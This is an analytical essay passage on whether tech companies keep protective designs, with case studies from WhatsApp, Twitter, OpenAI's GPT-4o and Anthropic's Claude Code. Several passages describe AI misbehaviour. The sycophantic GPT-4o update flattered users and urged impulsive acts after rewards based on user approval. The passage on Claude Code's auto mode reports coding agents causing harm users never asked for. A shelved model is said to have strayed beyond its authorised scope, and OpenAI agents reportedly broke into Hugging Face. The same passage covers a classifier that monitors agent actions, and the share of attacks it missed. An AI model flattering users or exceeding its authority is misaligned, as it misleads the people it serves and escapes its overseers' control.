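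Algorithmic pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three other economists inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software, so an experiment that gave it to one station in each pair would have missed the rise in what drivers paid. The software was not a protective design, so the study doesn't show whether such designs work. It does show that an AI system can have an effect on a market that appears only when rival firms also use it.

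By contrast, the experiments on friction in AI assistants measured effects on individual users over minutes or hours. An insurer can use them to learn which screen helps a handler notice an error, but the effects on the whole market are still mostly inferred by reasoning. Simulations may be more useful here than for social media, at least where the users are AI agents. If customers send agents to choose their insurance, a researcher can test the same models that will choose, without assuming that a model behaves like a person. The simulated market in which AI agents rewarded exaggerating platforms until someone recorded past results is an early example. Its weak point is the simulated firms, because real companies would look for ways around the record.

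For human claimants, a regulator could run the test on whole regions. It could require the answer-first step in 20 of 40 regions, picked at random, and pay independent assessors to work out what a sample of claimants in every region should have received. Comparing those amounts with what the insurers paid would reveal the $25 shortfalls that a count of refusals misses. Effects that cross regional borders could still distort the results. An insurer with one national team might rush files from the other 20 regions to make time for careful reading in the chosen 20, which would make the step look better than it was.

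## Do protective designs last when they cost users, speed or revenue?

If the regional trial shows that the answer-first step works but the regulator never makes it compulsory, insurers will be free to remove a screen that protects claimants but costs insurers money. According to the incentive objection, they will remove it. Technology companies have faced this decision many times, and a few have published how a protective change affected the use of their products and what they did next.

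### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

In 2018, mobs in India killed people after false rumours spread on WhatsApp, and the Indian government pressed the company to act. That July, in *More changes to forwarding* (2018), WhatsApp announced a test that limited users to forwarding a message to 20 chats at once in most countries and five in India. Fortune (2018) described India as WhatsApp's biggest market, with 200 million of its 1.5 billion monthly users. In India, WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. Six months later it extended the five-chat limit to all users. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it cut the limit to one chat for messages already forwarded many times.

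Low forwarding limits can greatly reduce how far a message spreads, because forwarding compounds. If one person in each chat forwards a message to *k* more chats, the *n*th round reaches *k*ⁿ chats. The third round reaches 8,000 chats with a limit of 20, 125 with a limit of five, and one with a limit of one. Real messages spread much less because most people don't forward them. The limits also apply to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the message again.

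According to WhatsApp, the early limits cut forwarding by 25 per cent worldwide. After the one-chat limit, a spokesperson quoted by 9to5Google (2020) said that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 per cent. The 70 per cent figure covers only the messages the new limit targeted, and neither figure measures whether fewer people believed rumours or were harmed by them.

WhatsApp kept tightening its forwarding limits. By April 2022 it was restricting messages marked "forwarded many times" to one group at a time, according to The Star's *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (2022). By then it had kept a protective design for almost four years despite a large drop in one kind of use, and no law required it to. Of these cases, this is the best counterexample to the incentive objection.

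WhatsApp's forwarding limits are not very strong evidence that protective designs last when they reduce revenue, because the drop in use probably cost the company little money. The app showed no advertisements in people's chats, so it lost no ad sales when they forwarded fewer messages. Its users also had few alternatives, since a messaging app is only useful if their friends and relatives use it too. And WhatsApp described the limits as a way to keep the app private and personal, which was what it already offered people.

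WhatsApp's figures may also overstate how well the limits protect people. *Don't Break the Chain*, an independent analysis of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, found that users could easily get around the limits. Among content that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times, 59 per cent of duplicates lacked the mark. A company may find it easier to keep a design that determined users can evade.

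### Two prompts on Twitter

In 2020 Twitter, now X, tried two prompts that asked users to think before sharing. The first suggested that users read an article if they were about to retweet it without opening it. According to company results reproduced in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33 per cent. Some of them then decided not to retweet, which Twitter said was fine, though it gave no figure for the lost retweets. Twitter planned to extend the prompt to all users and to shrink it after the first time. The smaller prompt would be less annoying but easier to ignore.

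The second prompt came shortly before the US presidential election. When users pressed the retweet button, Twitter opened a box for adding a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Many people didn't realise they could leave the box empty and retweet as usual. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 per cent, quote tweets rose by 26 per cent, and the two together fell by 20 per cent. These figures imply that quote tweets were rare before the change, and that Twitter lost more than ten retweets for each quote tweet it gained.

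In November Twitter presented the fall in sharing as a benefit because it slowed the spread of misleading posts, and it left the prompt in place while it studied the effects. On 16 December it withdrew the prompt, saying that it had not led people to add much thought, since 45 per cent of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters. In a thread quoted by Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment*, the company also gave the 20 per cent fall in sharing as a reason.

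The incentive objection explains part of this. Twitter earned most of its revenue from advertising, which depends on people using the site, and it withdrew the prompt that reduced all sharing by a fifth while keeping the one that reduced sharing less. The comparison is useful because the same company ran both prompts and faced the same rivals and political pressure. But the withdrawn quote prompt had also failed at its stated purpose, so a company that cared only about the quality of debate might have withdrawn it too.

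A less famous change from the same weeks is a cleaner test. Around the election, Twitter included a trending topic in users' "For You" lists only if its staff had added an explanation or a representative post. The protection worked, at least by the measure Twitter chose, as users' reports of abuse and other problems with trends fell significantly. Twitter dropped the requirement anyway because it left so few trends that the list became less relevant to many people.

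Twitter also withdrew a change that seems to have done no good. It had stopped recommending posts liked by a user's contacts, but found no significant difference in the amount of misinformation, and users discovered fewer new accounts. Twitter continued to put warning labels on misleading posts about the election. A count of withdrawn designs would include the changes to both recommendations and trends, but only the change to trends supports the incentive objection.

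### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It removed the update even though users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

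The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. In one stage, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

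Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, training favours the candid answer only when

0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* > 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*,

which means that *w* must be below 0.375. At a slightly higher weight, training favours flattery, even though nobody has altered the primary signal or asked for a flatterer.

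Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given a new version with that of users on the old one. The results suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release. They said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

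Users' approval was used in both training and the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, so the A/B test could not be an independent check. The insurers' supplier would make a similar mistake if it judged a retrained assistant by how often handlers approve its drafts.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said that problems with a model's behaviour would in future be grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

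OpenAI gave up a version of GPT‑4o that its test users had preferred, which suggests that companies are willing to accept some loss. But the harm was unusually easy to see, because anyone could ask ChatGPT a question and read the flattery in its reply. If the model had instead become slightly worse at disagreeing with people about their health, the harm would have been much harder to notice. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help only with flattery that people eventually tire of.

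### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, said paying users could keep the old model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said it would track GPT-4o usage in deciding when to retire it. OpenAI (2026) later said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth".

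The removal was part of a product launch, not a safety measure, but it affected users' safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests in which clinicians judged answers in difficult conversations. An October version of GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o when users showed signs of emotional reliance, and 52 per cent fewer when they talked about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on cases chosen to be hard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

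OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users it had claimed in April. The company dealt with part of the risk by passing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This let it give subscribers back the model they liked while limiting that model's use in the conversations where it did worst.

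OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then it had made its newer models more like GPT-4o. It said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth, and it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

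Competition also influenced these decisions. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and the company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. By then there were five wrongful death lawsuits against it. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to the Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

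In the same month, OpenAI was both strengthening its safeguards for people in distress and trying to make ChatGPT more appealing. The two aims can coexist, because a warm model can still refuse to endorse a delusion. The safeguards risk losing fewer users than a cooler tone would, because they change only a small share of conversations, while every user notices the tone.

OpenAI also stopped giving free users a feature that made answers slower. GPT-5 came with a router, software that sent harder questions to "reasoning" models, which can take minutes to reply. Altman said that it had raised use of these models among free users from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. The Decoder writes that an unnamed source told reporters the router had reduced the number of daily users, and the slower models were also expensive to run. The router was meant to improve answers, not to provide protection, but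 a design that makes an AI system stop and check its work would face the same loss of users and high running costs.

### Break reminders

Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI began asking ChatGPT users during long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. The example reminder in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI still listed the reminders among its safeguards in October. It has published no figures on how many people take a break or how much less they use ChatGPT afterwards.

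OpenAI's break reminders probably cost it little revenue. The company says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks. Someone who stops at midnight and comes back the next morning is a success by that measure. Subscribers also pay the same fee however long they chat, and each extra message adds to OpenAI's computing costs. A company whose advertising revenue depends on time spent would lose much more from break reminders.

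The reminders may also do little, because a person who wants to continue needs only one click, as with TikTok's screen-time tools. That the reminders have lasted is therefore weak evidence that companies keep protective designs when they reduce user numbers, speed or revenue.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on a developer's computer. A bad command can delete a database or publish a password, so Anthropic set its agent, Claude Code, to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this protection meant that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some switched the checks off altogether.

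Most users who still saw permission prompts had stopped reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Many of the approvals must be correct, because most commands are harmless. Still, 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. But users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presented for approval. Although some of those rejections must reflect taste and not danger, they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than their fiftieth permission prompt.

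Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a second AI system, a classifier, to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. To compare the two, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a harmless one in a permission prompt. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The table gives the number of commands in each category, calculated from Anthropic's totals.

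| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

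Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI has taken a similar path with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex, a second agent approves low-risk requests so that people have to stop less often.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which gains from the change. Agents that run for longer do more paid work, and Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though the keenest teams may have adopted it first. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per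 cent of those in auto mode. Developers chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

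The approval prompts slowed people down and didn't last, as the incentive objection predicted. But users aren't necessarily less safe without them. If Anthropic's results hold up, the company replaced a protection that had mostly stopped working with one that works better and takes less of the user's time. A law requiring a human to approve every command would have preserved the worse design.

The insurers might take this as a reason to replace their handlers with a second AI system that checks every refusal. It could well catch more errors than a handler who approves drafts in seconds. But an insurer has much less reason to want a good checker, because it gains when the checker misses a wrongful refusal. A company that sells AI agents wants its classifier to catch bad commands, as its customers do, because a developer whose database disappears will blame the company.

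### Two release decisions

Companies also make protective commitments about whether to build or release a model at all. Two such decisions in 2026 went in opposite directions. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This comes close to writing the incentive objection into company policy, because the protection now depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are.

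In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI thus gave up sales from a new model, at least for a while, during intense competition.

The decisions are less comparable than they look. Anthropic withdrew a promise about situations that might arise, and it could still pause if one did. OpenAI was deciding what to do with a specific model that had failed a test. It also had more to fear from a mistake, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and a US senator had opened an investigation. OpenAI could also still release the shelved model later.

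### Why some designs lasted

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain the differences. The entries are rough judgements. "Room to act" means how easily the company could make its product less convenient without losing customers to rivals.

| Case | Cost to the company | Room to act | Visibility of the harm | Outside pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's forwarding limits | Fewer messages, little revenue | Large | High, after killings in India | Strong | WhatsApp kept and tightened them |
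| Twitter's read-first prompt | Some lost retweets | Moderate | Low | Strong before the election | Twitter planned to extend it |
| Twitter's quote prompt | A fifth of sharing | Moderate | Low | Strong before the election, weaker afterwards | Twitter withdrew it within months |
| Rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update | A version that test users liked | Moderate | High, within days | Strong, from users | OpenAI restored the old version |
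| First removal of GPT-4o | Anger among paying users | Moderate | Low for most users | Strong, but against the change | OpenAI reversed it within days |
| ChatGPT's break reminders | Probably small | Moderate | Mixed | Growing concern about mental health | OpenAI still had them in October 2025 |
| Approval of each command in Claude Code | Long interruptions | Small | Low until something breaks | Weak | Anthropic replaced them with a classifier |
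| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Possibly the loss of its position | Small | Low, because the harm was hypothetical | Weak | Anthropic dropped it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Moderate | High, after the July attack | Strong | OpenAI held the model back |

The loss of users, speed or revenue explains much of whether companies keep protective designs. WhatsApp's limits, the read-first prompt and the break reminders all sacrificed fairly little, and companies kept them at least until the end of the available record. But OpenAI's two rollbacks, in April 2025 and September 2026, sacrificed more than some of the designs that companies abandoned. In both rollbacks, the harm was easy to see and to trace to one company. With the trends list, the harm was hard to see and trace. Twitter had evidence of a benefit, but no individual user would have noticed losing it.

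The effect of having room to act is less clear. WhatsApp had plenty of room and used it well, but the earlier example of Amazon's search results suggests that a dominant company can use the same freedom to make its product worse. Anthropic's policy treats a lead as a condition for caution, but this is not evidence that a leading company will be cautious.

Outside pressure was strong in most cases where a company accepted a loss of users, speed or revenue, but such pressure doesn't always favor safety. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery and, four months later, used the same channel to complain about losing the model. OpenAI responded to both groups within days. Users usually notice when a protective design annoys them, but not when one would have helped them.

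The insurers' answer-first step does badly on this list. It is expensive, hardly anyone sees the harm it prevents, and the claimants who would want it don't know one another. Without a law, its best chance of lasting is probably that someone finds a much cheaper version, as Anthropic claims to have done for permission prompts, or that a newspaper publicizes wrongful refusals.

### The cases nobody publishes

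These nine cases illustrate the patterns but can't show how common they are, because companies and journalists choose which cases the public hears about. Twitter had a reason to publish the success of its read-first prompt, and OpenAI explained the flattering update only after millions of people could see that something was wrong. If a company quietly drops a protection that few users noticed, the change may go unreported.

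The largest gap in the evidence is the designs that companies never released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies test 100 protective designs, reject 90 because A/B tests show a fall in use, release ten and keep six. Someone who studied only the released designs would conclude that 60 per cent of protective designs last, when the true figure is 6 per cent. The insurers' supplier rejected the answer-first step after such a test.

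Selection can also make protective designs look less durable than they are. Reporters are more likely to cover a company that breaks a promise than one that has kept a dull safeguard for ten years. Many products contain small protective delays, such as a confirmation before deleting an account, that have lasted so long that people no longer think of them as protective. The companies that own these products would have no reason to publish case histories of the delays.

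Companies also choose which measures to report. WhatsApp reported that forwards fell but not whether beatings did, and Twitter reported the change in retweets to the nearest per cent but gave no revenue figures. Medical researchers reduced a similar problem by registering trials before starting them, so that a record exists even if the result is unwelcome. An insurance regulator could require the supplier to register every trial of a claims screen in advance, and to report which version it kept, how that version affected handling times, and how many wrongful refusals each version let through.
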